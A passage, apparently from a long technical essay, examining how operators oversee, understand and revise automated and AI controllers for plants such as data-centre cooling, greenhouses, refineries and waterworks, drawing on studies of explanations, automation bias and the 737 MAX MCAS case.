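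When a controller applies setpoints without staff review, its developers lose a source of corrections. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a month-long demonstration in 2021 at a Merck site in Pennsylvania. The software sent setpoints to the staff, who carried them out or gave feedback on the ones they rejected, and Phaidra used this feedback to improve the controller. An operator who disagrees with an autonomous controller can switch it off, but the developers can't tell from that which setpoint or constraint was wrong.

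In the demonstration, the recommendations cut energy use by 16.2% at one of the site's four plants. The results were weaker after separate controllers took over all four. Phaidra attributes this to the connections between the plants, which it later addressed with a fifth controller that coordinates the others. The loss of staff review might also have contributed, and the company doesn't separate the two explanations in its account.

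When a controller only gives advice, an operator who has to approve hundreds of tedious recommendations may stop thinking about them, and automation bias makes that more likely. In the Trane trials, engineers regularly reviewed cases where the learned controller and the conventional rules disagreed, rather than approving each action, and found constraints that were too strict. This seems a better use of people's time, but those engineers had developed the system. A building's own staff would need the records and enough time to do the same.

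### What operators can see and change now

Most data-centre operators remain reluctant to hand over control to AI. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) reports a survey of 630 operators. Of these, 73% would trust a suitably trained AI system to analyse sensor data or alarms, but only 35% would let it control equipment. Only 14% would let it change the configuration, and Smolaks found no product that makes such changes. Common objections to AI in these facilities include loss of control, poor visibility into decisions and a lack of accountability for the results. The following year's survey, *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), again found that trust was highest for lower-risk uses such as sensor analysis.

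Deployment is growing all the same. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports energy savings of nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses that use software from BrainBox AI, which Trane's parent company had bought. Amazon plans to extend the software to more than 30 sites. Trane advertises its version with the phrase "no human interaction needed". The product page lists energy savings, comfort and reliability among the benefits, but doesn't describe how a facility manager could inspect a decision or change a limit.

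Phaidra says that operators at the Merck site can return a plant to local control whenever they need to work on the equipment, and that its learned controllers ran the plants 84% of the time on average by the end of 2022. A newer product, Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent*, changes setpoints within seconds as the computing load rises, which is too fast for a person to approve each change. Phaidra also sells Prism, a tool based on a language model, which it says lets operators ask questions in ordinary language about sensor data, equipment manuals and the sequence of operations. Prism could help them find out why a limit exists if somebody wrote the reason down. Finding that reason is a different task from explaining why a learned controller chose a particular setpoint.

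A sample from a research simulator shows how such an explanation can go wrong. Hewlett Packard's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation* includes a language model's explanation of why a learned controller sent the most coolant to branch 3 of a cooling system. The reason given is "targeting demand". But if the six readings are the temperatures and heat loads of the three branches in order, as their sizes suggest, branch 3 was the coolest and had the lowest load. The page describes the aim as "plausible reasoning", and an operator who relied on this explanation might leave a faulty rule in place.

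Vendors also expect customers to relax constraints over time. Phaidra's *AI controls support AI demand surge* (2024) includes a diary by a fictional data-centre operator, whose team starts with limits much tighter than those promised to its customer and plans to loosen them after a few months of stable control. The diary is marketing, but the procedure resembles Google's plan. Months of stable operation show that the controller works within the narrow limits but provide little evidence about how it will behave outside them, where it has hardly any data and its predictions are least reliable. Loosening a limit in small steps and checking after each one would reduce the risk from effects that appear quickly, such as temperature changes, but not from slow ones, such as wear.

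*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system that treats some limits more strictly. The learned controller adjusts the valves that supply chilled water to each unit. A separate layer, which learning cannot change, prevents it from moving a valve by more than 10 percentage points per five-minute step. Within that limit, the controller's rules can change every night, when the system trains a new version on the building's records, scores it and can replace the old one automatically. An operator may therefore read an explanation of a version that is no longer running the next day.

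The system still runs in shadow mode on 104 units, recording what it would do while the existing controls operate the valves. A unit can move to live control after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, or when an operator promotes it. The system demotes the unit automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds look lenient, and an operator would want to know what counts as a violation before relying on them.

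Shadow mode could also help engineers check a relaxed constraint before it goes live, a step that Luo and colleagues don't describe. The engineers could run a copy of the controller with the new limit for a few weeks and list the actions it would take that the current one would not. The facility manager could then look for actions that defeat the purpose of the old limit. The copy wouldn't show how the building responds to those actions, because it doesn't carry them out. After replaying sixty days of data, Ali and colleagues consider their own controller fit to take control, but they likewise conclude that only a live pilot can show whether it outperforms the existing one.

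## Showing operators which limit drives a predictive controller

The engineers in the cooling trials had to work out by hand which limits were too strict. Model predictive control, a method common in refineries and chemical plants, makes this easier, because the calculation that chooses the actions can also show, for each limit, how much the controller's performance would improve if that limit were loosened slightly. The calculation does not show why somebody set the limit.

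### Planning ahead at every step

A predictive controller repeats four steps:

1. It measures the plant's state and reads a forecast of outside influences, such as the weather.
2. It uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different sequences of actions, often over several hours.
3. It selects the cheapest sequence that respects the constraints.
4. It carries out the first action only, then starts again with new measurements.

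The reason for an action may therefore lie in the future. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22°C with an upper limit of 25°C. The forecast is sunny, and without cooling the temperature would reach 28°C three steps later. The controller starts cooling now, although an operator who looks only at the thermometer would see no need for it.

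In symbols, the controller chooses a sequence of actions u to

minimise J(u) subject to g(u) ≤ b

Here J is the cost, g gives the predicted values of the constrained quantities, and b contains their limits. In the notation of the tank example, J and b belong to the goal G, while the predictions rely on the plant model P. A new limit takes effect at the next step.

### The price of a limit

Let V(b) be the lowest cost that the controller can achieve with the limit b. Loosening the limit never raises V, because every sequence that was allowed before is still allowed. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker multiplier, λ, is the rate at which V falls as the limit loosens:

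λ = −dV/db

The name comes from a set of equations that an optimal solution normally satisfies. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, introduce multipliers as weights that combine the cost and the constraints in a single formula, which for one limit is

L = J(u) + λ(g(u) − b)

At the optimum, a small change in u has no first-order effect on L, so only the direct effect of b remains, which is −λ. If the best plan does not reach a limit, loosening that limit slightly does not improve the plan, and the limit's multiplier is zero.

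Suppose that a greenhouse controller minimises energy costs while keeping humidity at or below 85%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) To dry the air, it opens the vents and heats the cold air that comes in. If the multiplier is 0.40 euros per hour per percentage point, the estimated saving from moving the limit to 87% is

0.40 × 2 = 0.80 euros per hour

This is only an estimate, because the multiplier changes as the limit moves. Suppose the lowest cost is 6 + 0.04 × (90 − b)² euros per hour for a limit of b% up to 90%, and that humidity never rises above 90% even if the controller does nothing. The slope at 85% is then exactly 0.40, but each further point saves less.

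| New limit | Estimated saving (euros per hour) | Actual saving (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 87% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The estimate is too high in every row. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* explains why this is typical of convex problems. In these problems, the curve of lowest costs never dips below its tangent, so the actual saving is never larger than the estimate. Many predictive controllers use nonlinear models that are not convex, so their estimates can also be too low.

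A second limit can cut the saving further. If the vents must stay slightly open to let in carbon dioxide, and humidity therefore can't rise above 86%, raising the humidity limit to 87% saves only 0.36 euros per hour. For linear problems, software can calculate how far a limit can move before its multiplier changes. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the manual for one such program, warns that the usual textbook method takes little computation but may give misleading results.

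Operators can avoid both errors by solving the whole problem again with the new limit instead of relying on the multiplier. This is often fast. Naagarajan and colleagues report 80 to 150 milliseconds for a comparison of this kind. But solving again doesn't correct errors in the model. If the model assumes that drying the air takes twice as much heat as it does, both the estimated and the recalculated savings will be about double the true savings.

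It also doesn't reflect any harm that J leaves out. A saving of 0.64 euros per hour comes to about 460 euros over a 30-day month. If damper air raises the chance of a 20,000-euro outbreak of mould by three percentage points a month, the expected loss is 600 euros, and the grower should keep the old limit. The multiplier is 0.40 with or without the mould risk, because J includes only energy.

### Limits at an oil refinery

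In industry, operators of predictive controllers regularly change limits themselves. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) presents a display designed to help them understand and adjust these controllers. *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture notes covering the redesign, shows how the display marks operator-set limits separately from engineering limits. This distinction matters for a revision because a multiplier doesn't show which limits an operator may safely move.

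Two decades later, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues found that many of the same problems remained (*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*). Operators sometimes tighten a limit because an instrument is faulty or conditions are unusual, then forget to restore it days or weeks later. The controller is left with fewer options and may make an expensive move elsewhere, such as cutting the feed to the plant.

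Elnawawi and colleagues worked with a predictive controller at the Burnaby Refinery in Canada. It has 108 variables and runs a unit that breaks crude oil into lighter products. Their main display has a row for each variable, with colours that show when it was free, when it was at a limit, and when the controller stopped enforcing its limits. To diagnose a problem, an engineer hides the rows that didn't change around the time it occurred.

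In one case, the controller suddenly reduced the feed. The display narrowed the search to about 30 variables, and the engineers traced the cause to a downstream column. The controller had been adding steam there to keep the product within its limits, which raised the pressure difference across the column until the controller had to cut the feed.

In the other case, the controller repeatedly lowered the reaction temperature. The active limit was a minimum pressure difference across a valve, and the controller's preferred way of maintaining that difference had reached its own limit. Loosening the valve limit would probably have restored the temperature, but that limit keeps oil vapour from flowing backwards, which could cause an explosion. An operator may therefore need to be most reluctant to loosen the limit that costs the most.

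The engineers needed their knowledge of the plant to reach both diagnoses. Elnawawi and colleagues collected informal feedback but did not run a formal usability study.

### Turning multipliers into sentences

Hierarchical Causal Abduction, the method proposed by Naagarajan and colleagues in May 2026, explains a predictive controller's actions in ordinary language. It uses three sources of evidence:

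- A knowledge graph records physical effects, for example that sunshine raises the temperature and ventilation usually lowers it.
- The multipliers show which limits affect the current plan.
- A statistical analysis of past records looks for delayed effects, such as heating that follows two hours after a drop in the outside temperature.

The program checks five possible reasons for an action in a fixed order, starting with an active safety limit and ending with a match to past patterns. It selects the first one with enough support. It tests whether a limit caused an action by removing the limit and solving the control problem again. A language model, GPT-4o, then turns the evidence into a short explanation.

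Naagarajan and colleagues tried the method on a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case in chemical engineering. They compared it with several alternatives, including LIME, which fits a simple formula to a controller's behaviour around one situation and ranks the inputs by their influence. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely each explanation matches one written by a person.

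| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Without the knowledge graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Without the analysis of past records | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without the multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |

The full method beat LIME in all three applications, though by much less in the chemical process. Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that every source of evidence is essential. In the greenhouse and the building, removing any one source lowered the score by 32% to 49%, which supports their conclusion. But in the chemical process, removing any one source made little difference, and the score rose slightly without the past records.

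The greenhouse result for the multipliers is also hard to interpret. The greenhouse's comfort limits, including a humidity range of 60% to 90%, are soft, meaning that the controller may cross them but adds a penalty to J when it does. Such limits have no multipliers, so the program identifies them by removing each penalty and solving again. This step may also have been switched off in the test. To allow damper air, an operator of this greenhouse would have to change the range or the size of the penalty.

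The scores depend heavily on the threshold above which a multiplier counts as evidence of an active limit. After Naagarajan and colleagues tuned the thresholds for each application, the scores rose to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical process. A new plant would probably need its own tuning.

Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists also rated the explanations, giving them an average of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). In direct comparisons, 68% of judgments favoured the method over LIME for identifying the root cause, and 62% favoured it for supporting decisions in a control room.

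Nobody tested whether operators make better revisions after reading these explanations, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies with operators to future work. The closest evidence is Naagarajan's blog post *How we made greenhouse controllers explain themselves*, an informal account of an earlier system. Growers argued with that system and "occasionally won the argument", but Naagarajan doesn't say whether they then changed a limit or how the crop did.

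One of the paper's own example explanations could mislead a grower. On a cold morning, the controller turns on the heating because the greenhouse would otherwise cool to 17.5°C. The explanation calls 18°C the "hard safety limit", but in the model 18°C is the bottom of the comfort range, and the hard limit is 14°C. A grower who believed the explanation might refuse to consider a harmless change. The reverse mistake, describing a safety limit as a comfort limit, would be more dangerous.

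The method can also name the wrong limit. In the main text, it ranks active limits by the size of their multipliers, which depends on the units. If a temperature limit in the invented greenhouse had a multiplier of 0.60 euros per hour per degree Celsius, it would rank above the humidity limit, at 0.40. Per degree Fahrenheit, the same multiplier would be 0.33, and the temperature limit would rank below it. The version in an appendix divides each multiplier by its threshold, which solves the problem only if the thresholds use matching units. The method is also meant to explain actions that respond to forecasts, but it sometimes attributes them to current conditions, with an error rate of up to 45% in the greenhouse.

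### Fitting rules to any controller

The methods described so far need access to the controller's optimisation problem. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use only the controller's inputs and outputs. Their program gives the controller many plant states, records its actions and fits if-then rules to the results. The rules are fuzzy, so several can apply at once to different degrees, and the predicted action is a weighted average of their outputs. A user can ask about the controller's general behaviour or about a particular situation. One language model classifies the question, and another turns the rules into a report.

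Yin and colleagues first tested this on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances by pushing a cart. Rules fitted around one starting position predicted the controller's nearby actions about 20 times more accurately than general rules did. But when these local rules controlled the pendulum, its path was no closer to the original than under the general rules, because it soon left the region the local rules described. Adding data from the whole range and from complete paths reduced the error in the angle by about 95%. An operator who wants to predict the effect of a revision needs rules that reproduce the whole path accurately.

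The second test used a small wheeled robot that had to avoid three obstacles. The fuzzy rules reproduced 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME. But they leave out the direction of the turn and every obstacle except the nearest, both of which an operator would want to know about. If the robot turns to avoid a more distant obstacle, the rules can only explain the turn by some other factor.

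The language model can introduce errors. Its report on the pendulum describes the controller as pushing against the motion. The rules give only the signs of the speed and the force, so the language model must have added the rest from general knowledge. The statement is probably right, but a reader can't tell which parts of the report come from the rules. The "user experiments" in the paper are imagined scenarios about an engineer, so they are not evidence of how real users would respond.

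### When a language model designs the controller

A language model can also revise a controller by writing a new one. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a model of a tank in which a heater warms gas. GPT-5.4 assigned the outflow to control the pressure and the heater to control the temperature, and it wrote the code for the controller and the simulation. The controller reacts to present and accumulated errors and adjusts for measured changes in the incoming gas, so it is not a predictive controller.

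Another program checked each piece of code and sent any errors back to the language model for repair. These checks established that the code would load and that its parts fitted together, but not that the controller would keep the tank safe. An optimisation program then tuned the controller over 55 simulations, using the score

average error × largest error

The tuned controller scored 26.5% lower (lower is better) than the workflow's own first version, which had deliberately cautious settings. This is not a comparison with an engineer's design.

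At the end, a person can inspect the report, confirm the controller or send feedback that guides the next round of changes. Luna Rueda and colleagues describe this step but do not test it, and their results come from a single run on one plant. A reviewer would need to check the score carefully, because it measures less than it seems to. The simulation moves each setpoint by 0.1 on a standardised scale, which creates an error of 0.1 whatever the controller does. The largest error was 0.1003 before tuning and 0.1001 afterwards, so almost all of the improvement in the score came from the average error. If a disturbance pushed the pressure 0.09 off target, the largest error would not change.

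The tuned controller also moves the outflow and heater more aggressively. The workflow records this, but the score doesn't include it, just as the greenhouse's J doesn't include mould. A person who asked for lower errors and checked only the score could approve a controller that wears out the equipment.

### One revision, four kinds of information

Suppose that the grower in the invented example uses all four methods to decide whether to raise the humidity limit from 85% to 87%.

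| Method | What the grower would get | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | An estimated saving of 0.80 euros per hour | Treating a cheap change as a safe one |
| Hierarchical Causal Abduction | The limit and forecast behind an action | Changing the wrong limit because the explanation names it |
| Explainable Control Framework | Rules for when the vents open | Assuming that the same rules will apply at 87% |
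| Design by language model | A new controller and a performance report | Approving a controller whose score omits an important cost |

Before choosing, the grower could run the existing controller in simulation with both limits and compare the costs, temperatures and vent movements. This would show whether humidity was the limit that mattered. The program could also fit new fuzzy rules to the controller with the 87% limit. For a newly designed controller, the grower could simulate disturbances that the tuning did not include.

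## Whether an explanation makes an operator's intervention better

The grower in the last example had time to simulate both humidity limits before choosing one. An operator watching a fast-changing system may have only seconds to decide whether to override the controller. An explanation can help the operator catch the controller's mistake, but it takes time to read, and an operator who misreads it may reverse a correct action.

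### Content, effect and cost

*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020), from David Garlan's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, considers software that adapts itself while an operator supervises and can step in. The operator may have information that the software lacks, for instance that a technician has just opened a valve by hand. An explanation can help the operator see whether that information matters, but it can also delay an urgent action or lead to a bad judgment. The paper presents a way to calculate this trade-off.

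In a later version, Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, describe each possible explanation by three properties:

- **Content:** the information that it gives the operator.
- **Effect:** the change that it makes to the operator's knowledge and ability to intervene.
- **Cost:** the delay and the risk of a bad judgment.

The software treats explaining as one of its possible actions and chooses it only if it raises the expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) illustrates the method with a news website that attackers may flood with requests. Whether to explain depends on how capable the operator is and how much effort the explanation takes to produce. Adepu and colleagues apply the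 method to a realistic industrial control system.

### An invented waterworks

The following example uses the same idea in a simpler form, and all its numbers are invented. A controller at a waterworks adjusts a chemical dose, and an operator can override each adjustment. The expected loss per adjustment is

p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)sL + D

Here p is the probability that the controller's action is wrong, c is the probability that the operator corrects a wrong action, and s is the probability that the operator changes a right action to a wrong one. L is the loss when a wrong dose goes into the water, whether the controller or the operator chose it, and D is the cost of the delay from reading an explanation. Suppose L is 1,000 euros and D is 20 euros.

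The waterworks can choose between a detailed explanation and a reassuring one. The detailed one lists every reading behind the action, which helps the operator find errors but also gives them more to object to. The reassuring one describes the action as consistent with normal practice.

| Arrangement | Wrong actions corrected (c) | Right actions spoiled (s) | Loss if 20% of actions are wrong (euros) | Loss if 2% are wrong (euros) |
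|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 0% | 0% | 200 | 20 |
| Operator, no explanation | 40% | 5% | 160 | 61 |
| Operator, detailed explanation | 70% | 8% | 144 | 104 |
| Operator, reassuring explanation | 25% | 1% | 178 | 45 |

When the controller is wrong 20% of the time, the detailed explanation saves 16 euros per adjustment compared with no explanation. When the controller is wrong 2% of the time, the same explanation costs an extra 43 euros, because the operator now has few errors to find and many right actions to spoil. The saving is

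300p − 30(1 − p) − 20 = 330p − 50

so the detailed explanation pays only if the controller is wrong more than about 15% of the time. The reassuring explanation has the opposite pattern. It helps with the reliable controller and hurts with the unreliable one.

With the reliable controller, the waterworks would do best without interventions, unless the controller's errors are much more harmful than the operator's. If an uncorrected controller error costs 50,000 euros and a spoiled action still costs 1,000, the expected loss at a 2% error rate is 1,000 euros for the controller alone, 649 with an unaided operator and 398 with one who gets the detailed explanation.

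The software can also show the detailed explanation only when an action is unusually likely to be wrong. If two sensors disagree, for example, that chance may be 20% rather than the average 2%, which makes the explanation worth the delay. But an operator who sees explanations only in doubtful cases will soon treat each one as a warning, which changes c and s.

The results are sensitive to the two probabilities, c and s. If the detailed explanation raised the correction rate to 60% instead of 70%, the loss with the unreliable controller would be 164 euros, and the waterworks would do better without the detailed explanation. Because c and s can't be derived from a model of the plant, somebody has to measure them in studies with people.

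Preparing operators in advance could reduce the delay. *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, SoS-VO's online summary of the Carnegie Mellon project for security researchers, describes an extension that decides when to notify operators of an upcoming task, so that they can start to understand the situation before they have to act.

### Accepting too much and intervening too much

In the waterworks, the reassuring explanation increases automation bias. Operators with this bias make errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the automation raised no alarm. All the pilots in one experiment followed a false alert to shut down an engine, although they said in interviews that they would not. A controller's long record of reliable work makes both errors more likely, because operators who check it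 rarely find a problem.

The opposite failure is needless intervention, which becomes more common with the detailed explanation. One possible cause is that people are less forgiving of a program's mistakes than of a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

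In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment, citing the everyday use of search engines, spell-checkers and film recommendations. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which most participants chose the algorithm when they had no information about its performance and turned away from it after seeing it make errors. Plant operators see both a controller's long record of good decisions and its occasional failures, so the same operator may check too little for months and then intervene too often after a failure.

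### Adjusting a forecast

If people reject an algorithm because they expect it to make mistakes, they may accept it more readily when they can correct it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this with a forecasting task. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a maths test. They could choose whether their bonus for accuracy depended on their own estimates or on those of a statistical model. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

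Participants learned which changes they could make to the model's estimates before they chose.

| Permitted change to the model's estimates | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 estimates | 73% | – |

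People were much more willing to use the model if they could change its estimates, and the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. They often changed the estimates by less than the limit. In the second study, people who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the estimates by 5.0 on average, and those who could adjust by up to 2 moved them by 1.3.

In both studies, every group that could make changes also had smaller average errors than the group that could not. The changes don't explain this, because an adjustment of at most 2 percentiles can't reduce the model's average error by more than 2 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of people who used the model, and cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse. Permission to adjust improved the results mainly by persuading people to rely on the model,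 which was more accurate than their own judgment.

The first study also had a group who saw each of the model's estimates and could use it as much as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who estimated without seeing the model's. Seeing the model's number first seems to have moved people's answers closer to it. This protected them from very large errors because the model was fairly good, but the same effect would make an operator less likely to correct a controller that was wrong.

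In a third study, 818 people used an assigned method for ten forecasts and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied, thought more highly of the model and were more likely to choose it for the next ten forecasts. Limiting the size of the adjustments led to better forecasts in the second round.

These experiments are good evidence about control, but they did not test explanations. Participants knew the model's average error and the facts it used, but not why the model ranked a particular student highly. Each adjustment also changed only a single forecast, not the model, so it resembled an override.

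A limit on adjustments also works differently in a plant than in forecasting. A change of 2 percentiles can do little harm to a forecast, but moving the tank's stop signal by one inch breaks the tank's upper limit. And if a sensor fails and the controller is badly wrong, a narrow limit prevents the operator from making a large enough correction. A waterworks that wants its staff to accept a controller could let them fine-tune the dose within a range engineers have checked, and keep a separate way to switch the controller off.

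### Judging a robot's route and a learned controller

The Carnegie Mellon project also tested explanations directly in an online experiment, described in SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10*. People judged whether a robot's planned route matched a given set of preferences about speed, safety and intrusiveness. One group saw only the route's predicted time, safety and intrusiveness, while the other also received a full explanation from the robot. People with the explanation were significantly more likely to judge correctly.

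This is close to what an operator does before an override, but a better overall score doesn't establish that the explanation would help in a plant. Suppose an experiment tested the invented waterworks explanations on a set of actions, half of them wrong. Without an explanation, people would judge 67.5% of the actions correctly, the average of 40% for the wrong actions and 95% for the right ones. With the detailed explanation, they would judge 81% correctly. That result would look like a clear success, yet the same explanation increases losses at a plant whose controller is wrong 2% of the time. If researchers report c and s separately, a plant can apply its own error rate.

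The people who repair a learned controller have a different task from those who supervise it. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) studied 54 software engineers using XRL-DINE, a tool that explains the decisions of a system that keeps learning while it runs. They measured how well the engineers performed tasks with the tool and how useful and easy to use they found it. The study is relevant to lasting revisions because such engineers might change the reward or the software, but the researchers did not test the results of a revision. The ratings also need to be considered separately from performance, as with the chat interface in the planning experiments.

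For learned controllers, producing the explanation can take a long time. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present EARL, a software library that uses counterfactuals to answer questions about a controller. A counterfactual is a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. They tested four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The controller reads 38 values, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and decides how many bikes to move and where.

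| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible situations | Share of readings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER-HTS | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast because, after many hours of training, a neural network generates the situation directly. The network doesn't simulate how bikes move, so it sometimes produces an impossible situation, such as a station that holds more bikes than it has room for. On average, about 26 of the 38 readings differ from the real situation, so an operator can't tell which of those differences made the controller act differently.

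The three RACCER methods search through situations that the simulator can reach. RACCER-HTS changes about 12 readings but takes more than three minutes to produce an explanation. In that time the tank from the opening section would fill and drain more than eleven times. That is too late for an override at a fast plant, but the delay hardly matters to an engineer deciding whether to change a rule.

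Gajcin and colleagues evaluated the explanations only by these measures and left it to future studies to test whether the explanations are useful to people. In the waterworks example's terms, they measured part of D but neither c nor s.

### Control rooms and cockpits

Nuclear plants have trained operators and realistic simulators, so they are a good place to measure the effects of explanations. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, reviews the evidence. It came out of discussions between Idaho National Laboratory and the Norwegian institute behind the Halden control-room research programme.

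"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In seeing-into transparency, operators can observe the automation's goals, reasoning and actions. In seeing-through transparency, the automation works so smoothly that people don't notice it and can concentrate on the task. Electronic stability control in cars, an example of the second kind, corrects skids without explaining anything and saves thousands of lives a year.

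The best-known design framework for seeing-into transparency is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which came from US military research. It predicts that people will do better as a display reveals more about what the automation is doing, why, and what outcome it projects. Skraaning and colleagues examined the experiments that tested this prediction.

| Outcome | Results with more transparency |
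|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes better, but not consistently at each added level |
| Workload | Mostly weak or insignificant effects |
| Trust | Sometimes clearly higher, sometimes only in parts of an experiment |
| Situation awareness | Small effects in one study, none in another, and no results in three |

(Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The report prints the effect sizes for it as 0.6 to 0.7 but calls them small. Values that high would be very large, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.)

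Skraaning and colleagues conclude that this evidence isn't enough to validate the framework. Different researchers put different information on displays that were supposed to have the same level of transparency, so the experiments are hard to compare. Skraaning and colleagues also say a control group without the added information would have made the test more thorough. The tasks were military, such as supervising robots, and people made decisions within a session instead of changing the automation's rules for later use.

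In a 2009 control-room experiment at Halden's simulator, seeing-into transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their core tasks. A larger display can therefore do harm beyond the seconds spent reading it, because an operator studying one controller may miss a problem elsewhere in the plant.

Too little information can be worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines changed how it flew. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing treated MCAS as a background function that would never need a pilot to intervene, and left it out of the flight manual and the training for the new model. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots struggled to counteract a system they had no means of understanding.

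Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but later merged it with the warning for a related system. Meeting minutes also recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The people who decide what operators learn about a controller may therefore have reasons unrelated to the operators' needs.

A long explanation during the dive would have been useless. Pilots needed to know beforehand what MCAS did and how to counter it, and they needed a simple signal when it was acting. An explanation given in training takes no time during an emergency, so in the waterworks formula it would mean a higher c with D close to zero. Despite these accidents, Skraaning and colleagues don't reject seeing-through transparency. They suggest it might have been safe if, among other changes, MCAS had compared several sensors before acting.

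They also distinguish comprehensibility, which lets operators understand and predict a controller's behaviour while it runs, from traceability, which lets investigators find out afterwards how and why it failed. A plant can give operators a short signal during operation and keep a full record for the people who later decide whether to revise the controller.

### When the change is permanent

A revision affects many later actions, so the trade-off changes. Suppose the waterworks operator decides whether to change a dosing rule that will apply 100 times before anyone reviews it. Let p now be the probability that the existing rule is wrong, with the other numbers as before. The operator reads the detailed explanation once, so the total saving is

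100 × (330p − 30) − 20

The explanation now reduces the expected loss if the rule has more than about a 9% chance of being wrong, compared with 15% for a single override. But the possible gains and losses are also larger. If the rule has a 20% chance of being wrong, the explanation reduces the expected loss by 3,580 euros. If the chance is 2%, the explanation increases the expected loss by 2,360 euros, because an operator who wrongly changes a good rule repeats the mistake 100 times.

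There is less evidence about such decisions than about overrides. The planning studies and the cooking game with the editable decision tree come closest because people could change goals or rules between rounds, but their tasks were short and had clear scores.

In real plants, people may also disagree about the goals. SoS-VO describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which 14 participants thought aloud while using a tool for setting a system's constraints and the weights of its objectives. The tool combined their preferences, detected conflicts and proposed ways to reach agreement. Participants found the conflict detection very useful and the process easier to understand. The study covered negotiation, understanding and satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether a system would run better with the agreed weights.

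An operator usually has time to test a revision before using it, and a test can prevent much of the harm. Suppose the waterworks spends 500 euros to simulate each proposed rule. The simulation catches enough bad proposals to reduce s to 1%, with or without the explanation, and never blocks a good one. If the existing rule has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss over 100 uses is 2,680 euros without the detailed explanation and 2,100 euros with it. The detailed explanation, which made matters worse without a test, now saves 580 euros because the operator still finds more of the bad rules and the simulation stops most of the needless changes.

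## Three Mile Island and the 2025 Iberian blackout

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and in Spain's grid control centre in 2025 had to change systems that were already in trouble, without being able to simulate the changes first. At Three Mile Island, they overrode an automatic response that would have protected the reactor. In Spain, they followed an agreed procedure for one problem, which made another worse. Investigators then had to work out how far the operators were responsible.

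### The stuck valve

In this type of reactor, the cooling water stays under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. The cooling circuit is connected to a tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it. A relief valve at the top opens when the pressure is too high.

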